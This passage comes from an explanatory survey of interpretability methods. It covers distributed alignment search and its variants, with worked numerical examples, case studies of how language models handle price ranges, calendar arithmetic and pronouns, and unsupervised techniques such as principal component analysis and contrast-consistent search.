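and it answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the base is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. Copying *p* from the source should change the answer to "true". But copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying *h*₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, so the answer stays "false" either way. The network does represent *p*, as the combination 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂. Swapping the value along that direction produces the same state as the input *p* = 1, *q* = 1, and the answer becomes "true".

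### The algorithm

DAS needs a high-level causal model and a set of base and source inputs. The steps are:

1. Choose a site and a subspace size *k*.
2. Create an orthogonal matrix *R* with as many rows and columns as the state has coordinates. The rows of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying a state by *R* rotates or reflects it without stretching it.
3. Pick a base and a source. Use the high-level causal model to work out the target, which is the answer to the base input when the variable takes its value from the source.
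4. Run the network on both inputs as far as the site, and multiply each state by *R*.
5. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
6. Rotate the result back with the inverse of *R*, and let the later layers finish the base run.
7. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target.
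8. Adjust *R* slightly to reduce the loss, keep the network's weights fixed, and return to step 3 with a new pair.

The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the target a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. DAS trains on this loss instead of on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) because IIA measures only whether the answer is right. A small change to *R* usually leaves IIA unchanged, so gradient descent can't use it to improve *R*. The researcher can still use IIA to score the finished subspace.

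To look for two variables at once, the researcher gives each its own block of rotated coordinates, and each block can take its values from a different source input. Training can stop at a poor solution, depending on the starting matrix, so Geiger and colleagues ran it three times for each setting and kept the best result.

### The formula

Steps 4 to 6 reduce to one line. Let *P* be the matrix whose *k* columns are the directions that DAS swaps, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Then

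new state = base + *PP*ᵀ(source − base)

where *P*ᵀ is *P* with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the difference between the two states by *P*ᵀ measures it along each of the *k* directions, and multiplying by *P* turns those *k* numbers back into a vector the size of the state.

For example, take a two-dimensional state with base (2, 1), source (0, 5) and a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). The base's value along this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the source's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. The swap has to raise the value from 2 to 4, so it adds two units of the direction to the base:

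(2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

The value along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1 in the base and −2.56 + 1.56 = −1 in the new state, so it doesn't change. The intervention doesn't use the source's value in that direction, which is 3. Whole-state patching would have replaced both values and given (0, 5).

The formula also shows that a researcher doesn't need to learn the whole of *R*. In Gemma-2-2B, *R* has 5.3 million entries, while *P* for a 32-dimensional subspace has about 74,000. When *k* is greater than 1, DAS identifies a subspace but no particular directions within it, because any set of perpendicular unit directions that spans the subspace gives the same *PP*ᵀ.

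### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on the shape-matching task from the previous section. The four objects are *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the answer depends on whether the equalities *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* have the same truth value. This time the researchers trained the network instead of writing its weights by hand. Each object was a random vector. The network had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and answered every test input correctly, including those with objects it had not seen in training.

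The researchers compared three high-level causal models that solve the task. One has a variable for each of the two equalities, one has a variable only for *w* = *x*, and one has a variable for the identity of the first object. They trained DAS on 640,000 interchange examples for each model.

They also tried two methods that work with whole neurons. The first was a brute-force search over windows of adjacent neurons. The second took the matrix DAS had learned and rounded it to the nearest one that only reorders neurons and flips their signs. The table shows the best IIA for each method. Guessing would score about 0.50.

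| Variables in the high-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute force, layer 1 | Rounded to neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In a 16-neuron layer, DAS reached 1.00 with eight dimensions for each equality, 0.97 with two, and 0.88 with one. These scores come from the training pairs, but overfitting is unlikely to explain them because the matrix has only 256 entries.

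A subspace that seems to encode whether two objects are equal might instead encode the objects themselves, and later layers could then compare them. To test this, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for *w* = *x* to look for the identity of the first object. IIA was 0.51, about chance. They also ran DAS on untrained networks. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

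### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS requires the researcher to choose *k*. Trying every size for a state with 1,024 coordinates would take 1,024 training runs, so researchers usually try a few and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), removes this search by learning the size and the rotation together. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS, still describes the manual search as a requirement of the standard method.

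Boundless DAS gives each variable a block of rotated coordinates with a movable start and end. Each coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy:

weight of coordinate *i* = σ((*i* − start)/β) × σ((end − *i*)/β)

new value = (1 − weight) × base value + weight × source value

Here σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a smaller β gives the block sharper edges. Suppose the block starts at 0 and ends at 4. When β is 1, coordinate 3 has a weight of 0.70 and coordinate 6, outside the block, has a weight of 0.12. When β is 0.1, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Soft edges let gradient descent move the boundaries gradually, which it couldn't do if each coordinate were simply in or out. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training and then rounded the weights, so that the final test used an ordinary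 swap.

The method was applied to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a task about price ranges. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the 4,096 dimensions. At sites where the method found no useful subspace, the block of dimensions it selected shrank to zero.

Each run took about an hour and a half on one GPU, and a researcher needs a separate run for every layer and token position they want to test. Wu and colleagues tested seven of Alpaca's layers, and their experiments took about two weeks in total on 16 GPUs.

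### Choosing the token position with HyperDAS

Researchers often assume that a model stores facts about a person or place at the last token of the name, but this doesn't hold for every name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to choose the token position, though the researcher still picks the layer.

The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the language model's states on the base and source inputs. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. For example, with the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it matches "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris". It then adapts a learned subspace to the description by reflecting it, which keeps the directions perpendicular. Replacing the subspace's contents at "nna" with those from "Paris" makes the model continue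 the base with "France". During training, the hypernetwork can blend several pairings. At test time each base token can match at most one source token, so training includes an extra loss term that prepares the hypernetwork for this restriction.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS with Meta's Llama 3 8B on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities and Nobel laureates. A method scores well if it changes the targeted fact, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. Averaged over five entity types, HyperDAS scored 84.7 out of 100, and a version of DAS that always used the last token of the entity's name scored 76.0.

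Much of this gain depends on letting the hypernetwork use different positions in the two inputs. For city names with three tokens, it usually read from the last token in the source and wrote to the second-to-last in the base. A version restricted to treating both inputs alike scored 76.9, barely above DAS. If a position stores a fact, the same position should work for both reading and overwriting it, so part of the higher score may come from finding a convenient way to steer the model rather than from locating the fact more accurately.

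A hypernetwork has more ways to exploit the benchmark than a single matrix does. It receives the fact that the researcher wants to change. If it also received the fact queried in the base input, it could score well without isolating anything, by learning to intervene only when the two facts matched. Sun and colleagues therefore hid this part of the base input from the hypernetwork.

Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training DAS for a single fact. For all 23 facts in RAVEL, however, one HyperDAS needed 68 gigabytes of memory, while a set of separate DAS matrices needed 110.

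### Narrowing the layers with PLOT

HyperDAS doesn't help with the choice of layer. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) does, by comparing the effects of changing each high-level variable with the effects of changing each part of the network. In the addition example, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 changes the high-level answer from 42 to 32. PLOT records changes like this over many pairs, which gives each variable a list of numbers called its effect signature. It builds a signature for each candidate site in the same way, by swapping the site's contents and recording how the network's output changes.

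PLOT then matches the two sets of signatures by optimal transport. This method distributes a set amount of weight from each variable among the sites, minimizing the weighted average difference between the variables' signatures and the sites' signatures. Most of a variable's weight therefore goes to sites whose swaps have similar effects. The researcher can swap the contents of the best-matched sites with no training, or use the matches to decide where to run DAS.

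Chang and colleagues compared these options on three tasks:

| Task and network | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, small feed-forward network | PLOT alone | 0.993 | 4 seconds |
| | DAS, all layers and sizes | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit numbers, small recurrent network | PLOT alone (best version) | 0.936 | 20 seconds |
| | DAS where PLOT pointed | 0.991 | 15 seconds |
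| | DAS at every step | 0.991 | 55 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | PLOT alone (best version) | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| | DAS where PLOT pointed | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| | DAS, all layers | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

In the multiple-choice task, the variables were the position of the correct answer and its letter. The full search took 520 DAS training runs, covering both variables at 26 layers and ten subspace sizes. PLOT reduced this to 20 runs by selecting one layer for each variable. Its small loss of accuracy came almost entirely from the position variable, where IIA fell from 0.922 to 0.881.

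Standard optimal transport has to send some material to every site, including irrelevant ones. In the multiple-choice task, this led it to select layer 6 for the position variable in all five runs, and swaps at that layer never produced the right answer. Chang and colleagues used a version that can leave sites unmatched. It selected layer 17 or 19, where whole-state swaps succeeded 69 to 78 percent of the time. This first stage evaluates a layer by swapping its entire state at the final token, so it could still miss a layer that holds the variable alongside other information.

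The hierarchical-equality result also suggests that DAS was compared with a weak baseline in 2023. In one run, PLOT used only six neurons for one equality and five for the other, and it scored above 0.99 on both without rotation. The best neuron-based score in the original experiment was 0.73. The two studies used different networks and test pairs, but the original search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, and including non-adjacent neurons might have narrowed the gap with DAS.

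The four versions of DAS differ in what they leave to the researcher:

| Method | Layer | Token position | Subspace size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses |
| Boundless DAS | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses | Learned |
| HyperDAS | Researcher chooses | Learned | Researcher chooses |
| DAS guided by PLOT | Optimal transport narrows the choice | Researcher chose the final token in the Gemma test | Researcher tries several |

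### What DAS assumes

DAS finds a variable only if the hypothesis is right, the encoding is linear and orthogonal, the site is right, and the input pairs are representative. When a search fails, it is often unclear which assumption was wrong.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read carries from the states of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to look for a subspace that could be swapped to change a carry and the one answer digit that depended on it. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6 percent of the time at an early stage of the model's post-training and 12.5 percent of the time at the end. Replacing whole states at eight tokens in layer 27 never produced that answer. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread out or encoded non-linearly,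 but that the results could also mean the location was wrong, the optimisation was poor, or the model doesn't use carries in the assumed way.

The hypothesis limits what DAS can find because the loss rewards only the changes that the high-level causal model predicts. In the hierarchical-equality experiment, an algorithm that stores the first object's identity would solve the task, but DAS found no sign of it in the network. Hypotheses can also be right at different levels of detail. The model with one equality scored 0.99 because it is a simplified version of the model with two. Wu and colleagues point out that even a perfect IIA doesn't rule out other correct descriptions, and that researchers can test only the hypotheses they think of.

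DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace and that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, justifies the second assumption by the variables' independence, but independent variables can lie along directions that are not perpendicular.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model adds (1, 1) to the state for "cat" and (2, 1) for "happy". A researcher wants to copy "cat" from a sentence with only that concept, whose state is (1, 1), into a sentence with neither concept, whose state is (0, 0). To avoid copying happiness, the researcher must swap along a direction perpendicular to (2, 1). This changes the second state to (−0.2, 0.4). The readout for "cat", −*x* + 2*y*, correctly gives 1, but the readout for "happy", *x* − *y*, gives −0.6 instead of 0. Swapping along (1, 1) would work for this pair, but it would also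 copy some happiness whenever the two sentences differed in it.

Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible map could replace the rotation in principle, including a non-linear one. They expected such maps to be hard to train and probably unnecessary.

How well the search works depends on the site, even when everything else is correct. In the hierarchical-equality network, the best IIA for the two equalities fell from 1.00 in the first layer to 0.67 in the second, probably because the network had already begun to combine them into an answer.

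Researchers also have to choose the input pairs, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. If the pairs are poorly chosen, DAS can find the wrong subspace. In the AND network, the answer depends only on *h*₁ + *h*₂, so swapping along the diagonal direction copies that sum and always gives the source's answer. With base *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and source *p* = 1, *q* = 1, the diagonal swap gives "true", as copying *p* should. If every training pair were like this one, DAS could settle on the diagonal. A pair with base *p* = 1, *q* = 1 and source *p* = 1, *q* = 0 shows that the diagonal is wrong, because copying *p* should change nothing but the diagonal swap changes the answer to "false".

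Chang and colleagues recommend scoring pairs where the variable changes separately from pairs where it stays the same. They did this for hierarchical equality and binary addition. Their multiple-choice test used only pairs where the variable changes, so the scores of 0.875 and 0.896 don't show how often the learned swaps leave the answer unchanged when they should.

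## What have these methods found in language models?

### Price ranges in Alpaca

In 2023, Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to study how Alpaca decides whether a price falls within a range. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if something cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

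| Algorithm | What it stores before answering | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds, as a single variable | 72% | about 60% |

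The boundary variables give predictions that neither input would produce by itself. For example, if the base price is 1.50 with a range of 2.50 to 7.50, and the source price is 9.50 with a range of 3.50 to 8.50, the answer to both is "no", because the base price is too low and the source price is too high. Copying "above the lower bound" from the source to the base should change the base answer to "yes", since 1.50 is also below 7.50.

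For each site, the researchers trained on 20,000 pairs and tested on 1,000. The scores in the table are the highest across seven layers and all token positions from the price to the end of the prompt. Picking the best site inflates every score but doesn't explain why the boundary algorithms did so much better than the others. The boundary variables were easiest to swap around layer 10, at a token just after the price, and appeared at the final token in later layers. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds and then copies the results forward to where it produces the answer.

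The subspaces also worked on new prompts. When the researchers trained DAS on a single range, 5.49 to 8.49, IIA was 94 percent, and the same subspace scored 95 percent on a range of 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 83 percent both when they put an irrelevant sentence about koalas or frogs before the instruction and when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Alpaca's accuracy on both kinds of prompt was 84 percent. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 71 percent, which suggests that Alpaca uses the same variables even when its answer is wrong.

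These transfer tests matter because DAS can find subspaces even in an untrained network. On a randomly initialised model of the same size, it reached an IIA of up to 69 percent, about the score for always giving the most common answer. It also found a subspace that made the random model favour "dog" or "give". But IIA fell to zero when the researchers repeated the transfer tests on the random model.

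### Quantities with units

Alpaca's algorithm resembles one a programmer might write. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found a less tidy process in a related task. They asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. A cruder method combines two cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

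Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple regressions to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer when comparing two quantities. For metric lengths in the smallest Qwen3 base model, the exact difference between the quantities explained 69 percent of the variation in preference, and the direction of the two cues explained 82 percent. For near-ties, where one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other, the figures were 2 percent and 76 percent. A model that relied only on the direction of the cues would have the same preference for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because the length in centimetres has the larger number and the smaller unit in both pairs, although the right answers differ. Accuracy fell sharply near ties.

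A regression can't show that the models use the cues, so the researchers intervened on subspaces aligned with the difference in numbers and the difference in units. The models' answers shifted in the expected direction.

### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

Llama-3.1-8B represents months, weekdays and hours as points on circles. It might therefore answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around the circle of months, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested which method it uses.

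They started by using DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, with 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs per task, all built from prompts that Llama answered correctly. The inputs were easiest to swap just before the MLP of layer 18, and the answer became available just after it:

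| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. These results show where the model does the calculation, but not which algorithm it uses, because moving around a circle and adding numbers would both involve these three variables.

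Feucht and colleagues swapped states between tasks to test whether Llama represents the answer to a months question as a point on a circle or as an ordinary sum. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are both March, whereas in ordinary addition they are different numbers. The researchers copied the answer subspace from a months prompt into an addition prompt such as "2 + 3 =". If Llama had added 6 and 8 to answer the months question, the addition prompt should now produce 14. In more than 60 percent of swaps, it produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. Months prompts with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, led to different numbers. In the other direction, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a months prompt tended to produce February, about as often as Llama gets comparable months questions right.

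Llama's mistakes also suggest that it adds. It answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent when the sum was more than 12. If it moved around a circle instead, both kinds of question should be equally easy. For months questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, swapping its activations into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, Llama seems to have added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

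The sum lies on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 4 and 14 coincide, while on the circle with period 2 it depends only on whether the number is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in addition prompts, then used them to change the sum in other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should make the answer June instead of July. This worked, but they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, so these features alone may not fully control the later layers.

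They also found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of its neurons, that write to the answer subspace for addition. Setting these neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86 percent.

The evidence for weekdays is weaker. The swaps between tasks made sense only if Monday was numbered 5, but steering worked best if Saturday was numbered 0. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They studied only one model and did not trace how it converts a sum such as 14 to February.

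### Pronouns and competing mechanisms

Sometimes several algorithms seem to operate at once. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* examines short passages in which a technician uses the pronoun "they", a customer uses "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician in the last sentence. People almost never get this wrong, but the ten models in the study were right only 43 to 82 percent of the time. The researchers considered three mechanisms:

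| Mechanism | How it chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | Retrieves the pronoun that the passage gave the technician | they |
| Recency | Repeats the last pronoun | she |
| Stereotype | Uses the pronoun the model associates with technicians | he |

They built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 examples each. In the source inputs of each set, two of the mechanisms predicted the same pronoun, so that the remaining one could be distinguished from them. They then ran DAS on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In an initial search over layers, every mechanism reached an IIA of at least 60 percent in every model, and two reached 100 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

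The mechanisms were harder to tell apart than these scores suggest. On the set designed to single out stereotype, recency scored highest in three of the six models. The researchers also froze each learned rotation and tested it on all three sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the group-binding and stereotype rotations scored 94 and 81 percent on the same set and below 40 percent on the other two, where the recency rotation did best. Recency appears to be separate, but group binding and stereotype seem to share much of the same subspace.

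The researchers next combined the mechanisms in a small model that predicts the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" from a weighted vote. The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, which they describe as accounting for 91 to 99.5 percent of the models' behaviour. These scores are not shares of correct predictions, and they are less impressive given that group binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. Removing group binding usually made little difference and sometimes improved the fit, whereas removing both recency and stereotype worsened it most in nearly all the models.

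Experiments on attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, gave more direct evidence of competition. The researchers looked for heads that copy the most recent pronoun and heads that retrieve the pronoun linked to the technician. Turning off one copying head in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent. Turning off 11 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy from 94 to 16 percent, while turning off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. Each test used only 50 examples.

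### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

The pronoun mixture follows an approach that Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, applied to a simpler retrieval task. A model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and must say what Tim loves. Earlier work suggested that models find the answer by position, which for Tim is the fourth pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a source input to test this idea against two others. It lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Copying the state at the last token into the original run should give a different answer depending on what that state contains:

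| What the copied state contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair in question (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

In lists of 20 groups of three linked items, position determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when the question was about the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20 percent of its behaviour for groups in the middle. The pattern was similar across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms reached 95 percent agreement with the models' next-token probabilities.

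*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* instead assigns each input to the algorithm that fits it best. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS showed that the numbers were still separate up to layer 4 and fully summed by layer 11. In the layers between, algorithms that had added only two of the numbers fitted some swaps but not others. The researchers ran the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs. They then found the largest group of inputs they could on which one algorithm reached a chosen IIA, set that group aside, and repeated the process with the rest. They assigned any leftover inputs to a trivial algorithm that specifies no intermediate steps.

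An explanation can cover more inputs if it is allowed to be less accurate. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm covered more than half of them when the researchers required perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while two combinations of algorithms covered 75 and 88 percent. When the researchers required only 80 percent IIA, both single algorithms and combinations covered all the inputs.

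Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use similar groups to find out what is missing from a hypothesis. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Use DAS or whole-state patching to find a site that partly fits the hypothesis.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and search for groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs pass both ways.
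4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of the early BERT study, which selected examples because they fit the algorithm. If the groups had appeared only by chance in the sample, a classifier couldn't predict them for new inputs.

Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to decide whether "(A and B) or C" is true. They started with a deliberately vague hypothesis, that a certain site in layer 7 holds the final answer. IIA was about 78 percent, even though the site held only C. After a swap, the network combined the source's C with the base's value for "A and B".

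A short calculation shows how this produces such a high average. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs. The swap gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts in these proportions:

| Value of "A and B" in the two inputs | Share of pairs | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 56% | 100% |
| True in both | 6% | 100% |
| True in one, false in the other | 38% | 50% |

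The average is 81 percent, close to the measured 78, but no type of pair scores near 81. The hypothesis works when "A and B" is false in both inputs, because the answer is then C. It also passes when "A and B" is true in both, but only because the answer is always "true" and the swap can't change it. When "A and B" is true in only one input, the hypothesis does no better than chance. Li and colleagues recovered this split from the swaps and added "A and B" as a separate variable. They then separated A from B by repeating the process at an earlier site.

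The researchers also gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", and tested the hypothesis that the model retrieves answers by position. Swaps gave the predicted answer in both directions for only 24 percent of input pairs. The search put questions about the first three statements and the last one in one group, and questions about the middle six in another. When the researchers used this rule to sort new inputs, IIA within the first group was 90 percent, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features raised it to 98 percent. This is a meaningful success because most swaps within the group involve different positions and should change the answer.

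High scores within a group are not always informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues trained a subspace to hold the language spoken in a city without affecting other facts, such as its country. IIA was 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping "English" for "English" should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also score well within these groups. The overall score is a better measure of the subspace's quality, and Li and colleagues concluded that the subspace is not a general representation of a city's language.

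### What the cases have in common

All of these tasks are narrow. The researchers used templates with short answers, and often excluded cases that were hard for the model. Wu and colleagues tried maths, logic, question answering and code on several models, but struggled to find tasks that the models could do well. They then limited the width of the price ranges because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. The pronoun study included only three English pronouns and at most one sentence about another person.

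In each case, the researchers also supplied the hypothesis. Even the swaps between months and addition tested an algorithm the team already had in mind. Li and colleagues' method can refine a hypothesis automatically to some extent, but it needs a task and a first guess, and most of their tests involved a single variable. The researchers who studied pronouns acknowledge that a single mechanism they didn't consider might explain the results just as well as their mixture of mechanisms does.

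The models studied are open and mostly small or mid-sized. In the pronoun study, searching for the best layer with DAS was too computationally demanding for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, so the researchers chose layers by swapping whole states on 200 examples. Wu and colleagues estimated in 2023 that their method could handle a model with 176 billion parameters one token at a time. Searching ten tokens together would have needed more memory than a single GPU has, even for Alpaca.

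## What can be found in the states alone, without labels or a hypothesis?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can only find variables that a researcher has already thought of. In other methods, the researcher runs a model on a large collection of texts, saves the states at one layer, and searches them for structure. Instead of labels or a hypothesis, each method relies on an assumption about the pattern that meaningful information forms in the states.

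| Method | Objective | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Find the directions with the greatest variance | Important information varies a lot |
| Contrast-consistent search | Find a direction that gives confident, opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation | Few features other than truth behave this way |
| Neighbor distance minimization | Rotate the space so that each state has close neighbours within every subspace | Features come in groups with at most one active at a time, and each group has its own subspace |
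| Mixture of factor analyzers | Fit regions that make the recorded states as probable as possible | States cluster, and each cluster varies along a few directions |

None of these objectives depends on the model's output, so these methods, like sparse autoencoders (SAEs), can find directions the model never uses.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average state *m* from every state *h*, then finds the direction *v*, of length 1, that maximises

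variance along *v* = average of (*v*·(*h* − *m*))²

The second component is the direction perpendicular to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on until there are as many components as coordinates. Using all the components only rotates the state, so it loses no information. A researcher makes the assumption only when keeping the first few components and ignoring the rest.

Suppose the recorded states are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The variance is 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the first principal component accounts for 94 percent of the total. If the next layer outputs "yes" whenever the second coordinate is positive, its output depends entirely on the coordinate that accounts for the other 6 percent. A small signal can have a large effect because later layers can multiply it by large weights.

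*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network with this problem. The network correctly output two properties of its input on every test example. The easy property was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly non-linear. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

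Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard properties arose because networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A non-linear property can also be computed through several different intermediate patterns, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggest that SAEs may also favor easy properties, because reconstructing a high-variance feature reduces the squared error more than reconstructing a low-variance one.

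Data from Huang and Hahn allow a similar check in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". To avoid repeating "John", the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They divided the 768 principal components at layer 6 into 11 blocks, then replaced one block at a time with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. The 32 components with the greatest variance accounted for about 78 percent of the total variance but only 4 percent of the summed effect on the answer. They also make up 4 percent of the 768 components, so they mattered no more than average.

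### Contrast-consistent search

PCA is more useful when the researcher controls what varies. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this by building pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they are true. They wanted to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false, without using labels, which people may be unable to supply for hard questions.

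Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No". The researcher records the state at the last token of each text. Subtracting the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, removes most of the difference caused by the words themselves. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two losses:

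consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would satisfy the first. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. The losses do not determine which of the probe's two possible outputs means "true", so in their tests the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

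Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted to give each answer equally often, were correct 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80 percent.

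A simpler method did almost as well. Burns and colleagues subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state in each pair, ran PCA on the differences, and classified each question by the first component. This reached 70.1 percent accuracy, so most of the success seems to come from how the pairs were built rather than from the two losses.

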